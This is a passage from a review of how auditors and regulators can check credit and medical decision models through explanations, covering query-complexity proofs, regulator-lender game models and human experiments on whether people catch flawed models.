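decision = sign(w·x + b), where w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d

Input i affects decisions only if its weight wᵢ is not zero. Suppose the firm answers each query x with the closest counterfactual x′, meaning the nearest case in straight-line distance that gets the opposite decision. The boundary between approval and refusal is the flat surface w·x + b = 0. Let x″ be the point on that surface closest to x. Finding it means minimising ‖x″ − x‖² subject to w·x″ + b = 0, which has the Lagrangian

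L = ‖x″ − x‖² + 2λ(w·x″ + b)

Setting the derivative with respect to x″ to zero, and then using the constraint, gives

x − x″ = λw, with λ = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖²

The counterfactual lies just beyond x″ in the same direction, so x − x′ is also a multiple of w. An input therefore has a weight of zero exactly when its value is the same in x and x′, so the auditor needs only one query to reach a verdict that is always right.

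Take a hidden rule with weights of 3 on income, 0 on age and −4 on debt, and b = −4, in arbitrary units. An applicant with income 2, age 5 and debt 3 scores 6 + 0 − 12 − 4 = −10 and is refused. Since λ = −10/25 = −0.4, the nearest boundary point has income 3.2, age 5 and debt 1.4. The auditor sees income rise by 1.2, debt fall by 1.6 and age stay the same, and concludes that the model ignores age. The auditor has also learned nearly everything else about the rule, because a direction and a point on the boundary determine it. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with confidentiality and suggest zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that let a firm prove a claim about its model without revealing the model.

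The result depends on what "closest" means. If the firm minimises the sum of the changes instead of the straight-line distance, the closest counterfactual cuts debt by 2.5 and leaves income unchanged, although income has a weight of 3. If the firm offers only changes that the applicant could make, age stays fixed whatever its weight. Applicants may well prefer these counterfactuals, but an auditor can't infer from either kind that an unchanged input has zero weight.

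The model also has to be linear. In the credit model from the last section, the postcode penalty varies with income. A low earner outside the flagged area would get a counterfactual that raises income and leaves the postcode unchanged, even though the model penalises applicants who live in that area.

### Anchors and decision paths

An anchor explanation gives a box around the submitted case. If the explanation is correct, the model makes the same decision for all, or nearly all, cases in the box, so the auditor can treat them as extra labelled cases that require no queries. In the worst case, these add no information. For a linear classifier with b = 0, multiplying every input by the same positive number never changes the decision, so an anchor could be correct but contain only positive multiples of the submitted case. The auditor then needs on the order of d·log(2C/ε) queries, where d is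 the number of inputs and C depends on d, which is about as many as it takes to learn the whole linear model from decisions alone.

Ordinary anchors did much better in experiments. On the Adult Income dataset, boxes of a fixed volume around each query let the auditor estimate the weights more accurately with less than half the queries.

For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path of tests that led to the decision. If the input of interest appears on the path, the auditor stops. Otherwise, they change a value on the path so that the case takes a different branch, then check the new path.

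| What the auditor receives | Worst case | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on random pairs, any model | About ln(1/δ)/ε pairs | 9 to 905 queries on average, on decision trees |
| Decisions only, linear model | Order of d·log(1/ε) queries | Comparison for anchors |
| Closest counterfactual, linear model | 1 query | Not needed; the proof covers every case |
| Anchors, linear model | Order of d·log(2C/ε) queries | Under half as many queries as without them, on Adult Income |
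| Decision paths, tree | Order of the number of nodes | 2 to 54 queries on average |

The largest reduction in queries came on a tree of 1,030 nodes trained on credit-default data, where the auditor needed 54 queries on average with decision paths and 905 with random testing. But every tree in the experiment used the input that the auditor was looking for, so the averages measure how many queries it takes to find a sensitivity. Ruling one out takes more queries, and after a repair the auditor wants to rule out the old fault. To be certain that a tree never uses postcode, the auditor has to see every path, and a tree of 1,030 nodes has about 515.

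### Honest answers

All these results assume that the firm truthfully reports the model's decisions and the agreed explanation of them. But a provider can supply explanations that hide what the model relies on. Yadav and colleagues consider two ways the assumption could fail.

If every answer comes from a different model, no auditor can detect this from the answers. The suggested remedy is for the firm to hand its model to a trusted third party, who answers the queries.

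The firm may instead give true decisions, perhaps because the auditor already holds some real ones, but false explanations. An auditor can test an anchor by sampling cases inside the box and measuring the share τ̂ that get the stated decision. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that this differs from the true share τ by Δ or more:

Pr(|τ − τ̂| ≥ Δ) ≤ 2·exp(−2Δ²n)

By this bound, an auditor needs about 18,400 cases for a single anchor to get within one percentage point with 95% confidence. About 300 random pairs would be enough to detect a sensitivity of 1%. If the firm is likely to lie, the auditor is better off ignoring the anchors, as Yadav and colleagues themselves advise.

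Counterfactuals are partly easier to check, because one query confirms that x′ gets the opposite decision. But the one-query audit relies on the claim that no closer case gets that decision. This is much harder to confirm, and for some kinds of model confirming it is computationally intractable.

### Checking explanations against past cases

Refused applicants who pool their letters can't submit new cases. They can only look for inconsistencies among past decisions and the explanations that came with them. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove how many such cases are needed for an audit. They start from the concern that people who receive explanations may have no reason to trust the provider, which they credit to earlier work by Bordt and colleagues.

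In their framework, an explanation for case x has two parts: a region R around x, and a simple rule g that is supposed to match the model f within R. Its *local loss* is the share of cases in the region where the rule and the model disagree:

L(x) = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in R ]

The auditor picks a tolerance γ and estimates the share of all explanations whose local loss is at least γ. The key quantity is the *locality* λ, the smallest share of the population that falls in any explanation's region. To test an explanation, the auditor needs other people in its region. Among 100,000 case files, a region that covers one applicant in a thousand will contain about 100 people, but a region that covers one in a billion will almost certainly contain only the applicant.

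The number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/λ. For any auditor and almost any realistic population, there is a model and a set of explanations on which the auditor gets the estimate wrong at least a third of the time if they have many fewer cases than that. In the other direction, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an auditing method that succeeds with a number of cases on the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ·γ²·ε₁²)

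up to logarithmic factors, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the errors the auditor will accept in the tolerance and in the final estimate. The two results together show that region size is the main obstacle.

Regions can be tiny even for simple models. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a population on three concentric spheres, where the model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. For a case on the outer sphere, any linear rule within a ball either is wrong for at least a sixth of the region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. That limit is one case in 81 with five inputs and about one in 1.2 billion with 20.

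This example is artificial, and real credit data could give more favourable results. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think anchors can remain auditable on tables with few columns, but argue that regions are extremely small for images, which they did not measure. They exclude Shapley-based methods such as SHAP because these provide neither a region nor a local rule. The exclusion is no reassurance about SHAP, because outsiders cannot check an explanation this way if it makes no definite claim about neighbouring cases.

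They conclude that groups of users, including those coordinated by non-governmental organisations, can never audit such explanations in typical high-dimensional settings. This seems right for audits of the explanations' fidelity, but it doesn't extend to every kind of audit. Even without the explanations, the same letters might show that a lender refuses far more people from one district than from another. The theorem also assumes that cases arrive at random. An auditor who can submit invented cases can place them inside a chosen region, so the region's small size matters much less. Those cases still have to resemble real applicants, which requires data about the population.

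### A regulator who sees only a summary

Regulators might accept an incomplete explanation if the alternative is banning complex models. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse this choice as a game between a regulator and a lender. The lender wants to predict repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator also cares about something else, such as equal treatment of groups or losses in a recession. The regulator can't take in the lender's full model f and sees only a linear regression of the model's scores on a few chosen variables, x_S.

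One available policy is to allow only simple models that use a few variables, which the regulator can control completely. The other is to allow any model but require the coefficients in the summary to take values β^P that the regulator sets. Under the second policy the lender deploys

f̂(x) = x_S·β^P + r(x)

where r(x) is the part of the lender's preferred model that the summary doesn't capture. The regulator controls what it can see and the lender controls the rest. In the postcode example, a summary based only on income would leave the lender free to keep the postcode penalty.

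If f^P is the regulator's ideal model, the regulator does better by allowing complex models when

min over β of E[(f − f^P − x_S·β)²] < min over β of E[(f^P − x_S·β)²]

The left side is the disagreement between lender and regulator that remains after the best possible summary. The right side is the accuracy the regulator would lose by replacing the ideal model with a simple one. The two policies may use different variables. The result reverses when the disagreement is large and the summary captures it badly, or when a simple model loses little accuracy. The regulator should ask for the variables that best predict the disagreement, rather than those that best summarise the model overall, which many explanation tools aim to provide. If the regulator is concerned about a racial gap, it should ask for the variables that best predict group membership.

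Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 US credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The model used 518 variables to predict default within two years, and each summary used five. They approved everyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85% and compared approval rates for non-minority and minority applicants in data not used to train the model.

| Policy | Approval gap (percentage points) | Prediction error (mean squared) |
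|---|---|---|
| Complex model, no constraint | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Complex model, general summary | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, targeted summary | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The general summary used the five variables most useful for predicting repayment. With it, the regulator's constraint cut the coefficient on the share of an applicant's accounts that had ever been delinquent. The coefficient fell from 0.256 to 0.143, so past delinquency counted less against applicants. The targeted summary nearly eliminated the approval gap, with almost the same loss of accuracy.

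However, the average gap in predicted repayment fell only from 10.1 to 4.0 percentage points, so a lender using a different cut-off might still approve the groups at different rates. The researchers also inferred minority status from names and addresses, which introduces some error.

In a second test, the regulator cared only about prediction error in a downturn, while the lender gave the downturn a weight of 20%. The targeted summary reduced the downturn error from 0.178 to 0.156. Blattner and colleagues conclude that both sides gain from well-regulated complex models. In this test, both gain compared with the simple model the regulator would choose, but the lender does worse than with the simple model it would choose itself. By the lender's own weighting, the average error is 0.123 with that simple model and 0.131 with the constrained complex one. A lender might therefore choose the simple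 model voluntarily. The downturn was also partly an assumption, since the test supposed that 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all default in bad times and all repay in good times.

The formal result assumes that the regulator knows how the data are distributed and where its interests differ from the lender's. Blattner and colleagues do not make the first assumption in an earlier version of the paper, for a July 2021 conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research. In that version, the regulator sets the rules before anyone knows what conditions the model will face, then audits the model after deployment. Complex models are still better as long as the distortion caused by the lender's interests is small relative to the uncertainty about those conditions, because simple models adapt badly.

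This version also shows why a regulator shouldn't simply punish bad results. High default rates may come from reckless lending or from an unexpected recession. If the regulator penalises both equally, even a lender that shares the regulator's aims will turn away creditworthy but risky applicants to protect itself.

### A firm that chooses how explainable to be

In both versions, the summary accurately describes the deployed model, and the lender can't make the model harder to summarise. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, let the firm choose. Their firm picks a level of explainability x and a probability p that its algorithm is free of misconduct. The regulator picks how often to audit, m. An audit detects existing misconduct with probability η(x), and the firm then pays a fine F. The firm minimises

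C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p)·m·η(x)·F

C is the cost of moving away from the technology's natural level of explainability. Ψ is the cost of compliance, which falls as x rises because the firm can find its own faults more easily. The last term is the expected fine. The regulator weighs the cost of audits against the harm from undetected misconduct.

Explainability therefore helps the firm comply, but it may also help the regulator detect misconduct. Suppose the chance of misconduct is 20%, the regulator audits half the time, and the fine is 4 million euros. If an audit of an opaque model detects misconduct 40% of the time, the expected fine is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 4 million = 160,000 euros. If a more explainable model raises detection to 80%, the expected fine doubles to 320,000 euros. With the chance of misconduct and the audit frequency unchanged, the firm will choose the explainable model only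 if it saves more than 160,000 euros in compliance costs, after paying for the explainability.

If explainability doesn't affect detection, the threat of audits always leads the firm to invest in it. If explainability greatly improves detection but does little to reduce compliance costs, the firm makes its model more opaque than it would have been without audits. Lambin and Raizonville conclude that forgoing audits or setting a minimum standard of explainability may be better in such cases. If the regulator can't detect misconduct in the technology as it stands, the firm invests in neither explainability nor compliance.

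Making firms disclose their level of explainability can also help or backfire. When detection doesn't depend on explainability, disclosure helps because transparency signals that a firm is probably compliant, so the regulator audits it less. When detection depends strongly on explainability, the regulator may instead audit transparent firms more, because those audits are more likely to succeed. Firms anticipate this and invest less in explainability. Lambin and Raizonville call this "regulatory opportunism" and find it where fines are small and explainability does little to make compliance cheaper. A regulator could avoid it by committing in advance not to target transparent firms, though that promise might be hard to keep.

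The paper has no data, so it can't show how common any of these situations is. It also treats explainability as a single number and assumes that audits never accuse an innocent firm. An auditor who reads a plausible but false explanation may accuse one, so the model probably understates the risks of explainability for an honest firm.

### What access each conclusion requires

An auditor can draw a few conclusions from explanations supplied by the firm. They show what the firm claims about its model, and they can contradict one another or the decisions that came with them. An explanation that lists a forbidden input is a strong lead, which the auditor should confirm with a query in case the explanation is wrong. An explanation that doesn't mention the input is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it, because the firm's honesty is in doubt, so supplied explanations can't rule out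 a fault.

| Conclusion | Access needed |
|---|---|
| The model changes its decision when this input changes | Independent queries, answered by the deployed model |
| The explanations match the model | Queries near the explained cases; past cases suffice only if the regions are large |
| One group does worse than another | Data on decisions and group membership |
| The summary the regulator relies on is accurate | The model's scores on a representative sample that the regulator chooses |
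| A complex model never uses this input | Usually internals, or exhaustive testing if the model is small |
| The audited model is the one in use | Control of the model file, or a trusted third party who holds it |

A regulator can produce the summary that Blattner and colleagues propose without inspecting the model. If it has the scores and the chosen variables for a good sample of applicants, it can run the regression itself. To choose the right variables for a fairness audit, the regulator also has to know or estimate which group each applicant belongs to.

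An auditor's queries can also miss indirect use of an input. Yadav and colleagues' sensitivity measure covers only direct use, so their audit of postcode would pass the failed repair from the last section. To detect a stand-in for postcode, such as the branch, the auditor needs data on real applicants.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe the only way forward is to give auditors more access, possibly to the model's full specification or its training data, but they leave open which kind would be enough. An auditor who can see the model's internals no longer depends on the firm's answers, but still has to interpret those internals correctly. The timing of access also matters. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) distinguish scrutiny before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. An auditor can query the model in the middle stage, before anyone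 is refused a loan, but real outcomes are available only after deployment.

Query access might also give firms less reason to obscure their models. In the examples that Lambin and Raizonville compute, firms are most likely to do this when audits work badly on opaque models and much better on explainable ones. Paired queries work the same way on both kinds of model, so a regulator who can run them has less to gain from a firm's transparency.

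## Experiments in which people judge a flawed model

The proofs in the last section assume an auditor who draws every inference that an explanation allows. Few researchers have checked what people do with an explanation of a model that is wrong. Suh and colleagues estimate that 0.7% of explainability papers include any human study, though their method probably underestimates the share. They searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human feedback" and "end-user evaluation" and reviewed by hand only the 253 papers that matched, so they missed any paper that mentioned its human study only in the main text. An earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, found user tests in one in five of 300 papers from leading machine-learning conferences. Even so, the true share would reach 7% only if the keyword search had missed nine of every ten human studies.

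Many of the 128 studies the search found provide little evidence on whether people catch faults. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Many recruited college students to try out tools meant for doctors or pilots. Many only asked participants whether the output was explainable or had them compare it with a plainly worse alternative. An experiment on vulnerabilities has to give people a model the researchers know is flawed and count how many notice the flaw. The most informative such experiments tested consumers and clinicians, not regulators or auditors.

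### The British credit trial

The Financial Conduct Authority trial by Belton and colleagues is large enough to show that the effect of an explanation depends on the kind of error. They built a small decision tree from credit files to predict who would miss a payment in the next twelve months. They used it to write five applications: one correctly approved, one correctly refused and three wrongly refused. After being warned that the algorithm could make mistakes, each of the 8,860 participants imagined being the applicant and accepted or challenged every decision.

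The three wrong refusals had different causes. In one, the lender's data showed a debt-collection account that, according to the applicant's own profile, did not exist. Another was based only on debt collection, and the tree did not use the applicant's income of £180,000 or the fact that they were using only 11% of their available credit. In the third, the tree did not use an income of £280,000. Participants could verify only the wrong record. To catch the other two errors, they had to decide for themselves that the refusal made no sense.

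The comparison group saw an overview of all the available data, with the source of each input and the average among past applicants. A second explanation listed only the inputs the algorithm considered, with their importance and direction. A third combined parts of both, and a fourth added the exact decision rule. In the table, the data-overview column shows the percentage of participants who answered correctly or felt confident. The other columns show the difference from that column in percentage points, and differences of 2 points or more are statistically significant.

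| | Data overview | Inputs and importance | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Error: wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Error: overreliance on one input | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Error: ignored input | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Knew what role the algorithm played | 46% | −5 | −1 | −12 |
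| Confident of challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The overall figures depend on the mix of cases. If all three errors had been wrong records, two of the more detailed explanations would have looked slightly helpful. An auditor's caseload will have a different mix, so the rows for single errors are a better guide.

People with the data overview were better at telling a sensible refusal from a senseless one, at least in these few cases. They caught more errors, yet accepted the correct refusal as often as the other groups did, so they were not simply challenging everything. People who had the decision rule caught the ignored income only 31% of the time. They were also the least likely to know that the algorithm was meant to compare applicants with similar profiles and flag risky ones for manual review.

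The trial can't show that any of the four explanations is better or worse than none, because it had no group without an explanation. The researchers left that group out because they thought that asking people to judge a decision with no information about it would not be very informative. They also partly set the standard of correctness themselves. A refusal counted as wrong if it disagreed with their prediction of missed payments, but a participant who accepted it may have had a defensible view of credit risk.

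The third limitation affects the main result. Compared with the data overview, the other explanations added detail about the algorithm's logic but left out the inputs the algorithm did not consider. People with the overview could see the ignored income in the explanation itself, next to the average for past applicants. The missing rows, rather than the added detail, may explain part of the drop in how many people caught the two errors of logic. Comparing the last two columns avoids this problem because those explanations differ only in the decision rule. Adding the rule reduced the share of people who caught the wrong record from 95% to 93%, the overreliance from 71% to 59%, and the ignored input from 36% to 31%.

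### Overload and confirmation

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses, though they call any such explanation speculative. One is that having more to read overloads people, so they miss errors. This would explain why people found the wrong record slightly more often with the shorter lists of inputs. It also agrees with *Manipulating and measuring model interpretability*, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others (2021), which the FCA researchers regard as the closest precursor to their trial. According to their summary of it, more information about a model can make its mistakes harder to detect.

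Overload explains the larger effects less well. The data overview contained more data points than any other explanation, but its readers did best on both logic errors.

The other hypothesis, confirmation, is that people given a rule check only whether the algorithm followed it. This fits both the drop from 71% to 59% and the increase in confidence, because checking a rule feels like checking the decision. A direct test would have people commit to their own decision before they see the rule. If confirmation is the cause, the drop should then be much smaller.

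### A model that read age as pneumonia

Specialists have knowledge that consumers lack, so they may be able to notice when an explanation makes no sense. The best test of this is a randomised study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI and then six with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw a saliency map, or heatmap, laid over the X-ray.

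University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model, which researchers trained to predict age but presented as estimating the likelihood of pneumonia. Patients aged 80 or over therefore got high scores. For one such patient, the heatmap highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, where bone density indicates age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, although the patient did not have it and the highlighted areas were outside the lungs.

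Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, prediction and heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

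With the biased model, clinicians who had heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so a modest benefit is possible, but even a 7-point benefit would leave clinicians worse off than with no AI. The heatmaps were also associated with a gain of about 1.5 points when the model was sound, so these figures give no evidence that they alerted clinicians to bias in particular.

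Jabbour gives a reason in the university's account: "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself." In the pneumonia case, a clinician had to notice that the lungs were dark, work out that bright bones might mean age, and then discount the prediction. The heatmap did not identify age as a factor. A sentence such as "this model gives high pneumonia scores to patients over 80" would have spared the clinician these steps. But no tool could establish that from one X-ray, because the pattern exists only across patients.

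### Prescribing with AI advice

Two experiments on intensive-care doctors examined what an explanation adds to a recommendation. In the larger one, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 doctors to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Each doctor worked through 16 cases. For some, they had only the patient's data, and for others they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, what an AI system advised, or the AI's advice with a list of the inputs that mattered most.

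AI advice alone shifted the average fluid dose by 90 ml an hour compared with the same patients without advice, and advice with an explanation shifted it by 85 ml an hour. For the other drug, the shift was the same with or without an explanation. Doctors spent 83 seconds on a case with the explanation and 79 seconds with the advice alone, so they can't have spent much time studying the explanation. How useful doctors rated the explanations was unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice.

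Sepsis dosing has no agreed right answer, so the study measured influence on doctors rather than their accuracy or ability to catch errors. Its result still casts some doubt on the idea that an explanation helps a doctor decide when to trust the AI. Nagendran and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the result. The advice alone may already have persuaded everyone who could be persuaded, or the list of inputs may have been too basic. Doctors may also have settled early on a habit of using or ignoring the explanation because they had so many cases to get through.

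Some of the doctors commented that the listed inputs did not seem physiologically plausible. That could mean the model was faulty, or that it had found a real pattern doctors don't see, which is part of the case for using AI in medicine. A reader can't tell which from the explanation without further evidence.

The same team then recorded where doctors look when AI advice is unsafe. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, put 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by an experimenter. Each physician prescribed the same two drugs, then saw AI advice on a screen and could change the dose. Some of the advice was unsafe. Four explanations always appeared beside the advice, including the most important inputs and similar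 examples from the training data.

Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe. Their eyes came to rest on it an average of 962 times in the unsafe scenarios and 704 times in the safe ones. Nearly all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. The physicians seem to have noticed that something was wrong and looked again at the dose, without turning to the explanations to find out why.

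That reading is plausible, but 19 people are too few to establish it. Attention to the explanations rose by about a quarter, while attention to the whole screen rose by 37%, and the researchers calculated that the sample was too small to detect a difference of that kind. The physicians also did not simply follow the advice. Their final doses of the blood-pressure drug were much further from the unsafe advice than from the safe advice, though the distances were similar for fluid.

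The eye-tracking results are stronger evidence about self-reports. Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful the physicians rated each of the four explanations and how much they looked at it. The physicians rated the explanations as useful overall, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. They gave the training examples only 1.4, but looked at them more than at the other three explanations, relative to the space each took up on the screen.

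### A bad explanation of good advice

Jabbour's team paired a biased model with heatmaps that showed which parts of the image influenced its output. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that instead attached nonsense explanations to an AI system's ordinary dosing advice. In an earlier test with proper explanations, eight clinicians in China chose insulin doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with the AI's suggested dose, and then with both the suggested dose and an explanation, with at least a week between rounds. A panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses.

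| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The final error was significantly lower than the error without AI, but adding an explanation to the advice did not change the error significantly. Most of the improvement came from the four junior clinicians. The senior clinicians became more confident but barely more accurate. All the clinicians saw the same patients in every round, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

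To create the faulty explanations, the researchers randomly shuffled the inputs and their supposed effects. A specialist then removed anything that might by chance describe a rare but real situation. The clinicians saw these explanations in 10 cases without being told that anything was wrong. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians, who had also gained the most from sound explanations. With only eight participants and 10 cases, the study is a pilot at best, and its measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence.

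The sound explanations could also hide vulnerabilities. He and colleagues had doctors review early versions, then constrained the explanation method to agree with medical knowledge. In one example, a patient's insulin dose had gone down and his blood sugar had gone up. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the model's recommended dose. The researchers considered that wrong, and the constrained version shows it raising the dose. If the model really did respond to rising blood sugar by lowering the dose, the original explanation had exposed a dangerous fault and the correction hid it. Another constraint stops explanations from giving much weight to missing records, although an auditor would want to know if the model relied on them.

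The method still tries to match the model's output, so the constraints don't leave it completely free to depart from the model. But specialists scored the explanations for agreement with medical guidance, and that score rises whether an explanation describes the model more faithfully or only sounds more medically acceptable. An auditor who receives these explanations should also ask for the unconstrained version.

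### Fifty-one studies of medical images

The experiments so far could be unrepresentative. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which healthcare professionals evaluated explanations of image-reading models. The median study had ten participants, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias. They also counted how often the studies that directly measured an outcome reported a benefit.

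| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Reported a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians found the explanation useful for their work | 22 | 20 |
| Clinicians could understand it | 33 | 25 |
| Clinicians trusted the system more | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnoses improved | 34 | 23 |
| Clinicians were less likely to accept wrong predictions | 6 | 2 |

Explanations do well on what clinicians report about them and worst on the outcome that matters most for finding faults. Even the number of studies counted as showing better diagnoses is probably too high. In one study that the review cites as positive, Jin and colleagues had 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The map added only 0.8 points of the 6-point gain, and that difference was not statistically significant. When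 the map prompted neurosurgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were incorrect. A regulator who reads that "explainable AI" improved diagnosis should ask for the result with the same AI and no explanation.

The six studies that directly tested resistance to wrong predictions had 86 participants in total. Bergomi and colleagues included deliberately misclassified cases, but their ten clinicians still went along with the AI 86% of the time, whatever explanation they saw. Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast-cancer model. The clinicians made less accurate diagnoses with the detailed explanations than with the simplest one, and understood the detailed ones less well. Gallée and colleagues found that explanations raised six clinicians' confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. A study of 16 orthopaedists found no effect.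 The two positive results came from Cabitza and colleagues, who had designed their explanations specifically to make readers less compliant.

The review did not cover a larger experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues because the researchers had made the explanations by hand. They collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists reading mammograms. According to Ud Din and colleagues, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions. Because the explanations were handmade, defects in an explanation algorithm can't account for this result.

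Evidence from real hospitals is scarce and mixed. Carlile and colleagues put a model with heatmaps into routine use in an emergency department, where 45 physicians read chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. They found that the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Liu and colleagues reported a significant improvement in grading narrowed neck arteries at three centres. The two studies differ in both specialty and explanations, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

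### Reasons for the disappointing results

When people accept a flawed model's answers, medical researchers most often attribute it to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated answer and stop looking for evidence against it. Jabbour's biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points even without an explanation, which shows that a prediction alone can strongly influence people. In the prescribing study, Nagendran and colleagues cite a test of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly rejected wrong AI advice about a skin problem. They also describe an experiment in which people moved further towards an AI's answer if it came with an explanation, and a poor explanation moved them as far as a good one. If that is typical, the mere presence of an explanation can add to the bias.

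Automation bias can't fully explain the results of the British trial, because everyone saw the same decisions but the share who accepted the wrong ones varied with the explanation. Rezaeian's breast-cancer study provides some support for overload, since accuracy fell as detail increased. But the more detailed explanations also gave clinicians more reasons to believe the model, so the study doesn't separate overload from confirmation.

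Sometimes the explanation itself was poor. In one prostate study from the imaging review, radiologists rated every heatmap method badly, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. Better methods might help there, but they would not have helped in the credit trial, where people did worst with a decision rule that described the model exactly. The rule gave them everything they needed to see that the decision tree had ignored a large income.

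Training is the reason with the least evidence either way. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to rely on a model. Practice might teach people what a bright collarbone means, or it might equally teach them to skip the explanation, as the intensive-care doctors may have done within 16 cases. Experience with AI explanations also doesn't guarantee understanding, since 27 ophthalmologists who interpreted six kinds of output often overestimated their understanding of it.

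A few of these null results may be false negatives, because Jabbour's confidence interval includes a useful benefit and the eye-tracking and insulin studies are very small. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that an explanation reliably protects people from a flawed model, but not to show that explanations never do.

### Where explanations helped

People caught the wrong credit record slightly more often when the explanation listed only the inputs that the algorithm considered, though 92% caught it with the data overview. The list of inputs had fewer entries to compare with the applicant's profile, and a mismatch was obvious. This kind of explanation suits an examiner checking that a firm gave its model the right data.

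Cabitza and colleagues got their positive results in two studies that gave clinicians something to compare. In one, 16 readers saw similar past cases before deciding, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, and became both more accurate and better at judging when to trust the system. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that comparing alternatives forces people to deliberate, whereas they can look at a heatmap passively. This idea agrees with the confirmation hypothesis, but the two studies are small and come from a single research group.

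In the review's strongest study of counterfactual images, Mertes and colleagues randomly assigned 118 people to see either a heatmap or an X-ray altered to change the model's answer. Those who saw the altered X-rays scored clearly higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, so the result is weak evidence about clinicians, and the trust and satisfaction scores are opinions.

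Explanations in terms that specialists already use also look promising. Hamm and colleagues explained a prostate-cancer model through clinical concepts, and seven radiologists scored scans more accurately with it. In a separate study, ten radiologists who had only heatmaps for the same kind of task detected lesions no better. The studies used different systems, so something other than the explanation may account for the contrast.

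### From single cases to a whole system

Unlike a doctor at a bedside, a supervisor reviewing a credit model has weeks instead of 83 seconds, can ask the firm for more information, and is not treating a patient at the same time. The supervisor also gets no recommended answer on each case, so the form of automation bias seen in clinicians may matter less. The firm's conclusion that its model is sound could bias the supervisor in a similar way, but these experiments did not test that.

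An auditor's greatest advantage over clinicians is access to many cases at once. Clinicians who saw three predictions from biased models had little chance of working out that one of the models tracked age. An auditor with a few hundred predictions could sort the patients by age, compare the scores with the confirmed diagnoses, and see the problem in a simple table, without a heatmap. Jabbour's result gives reason to doubt safeguards that depend on clinicians catching bias one patient at a time, but it is much weaker evidence about what an auditor can find in the model's records.

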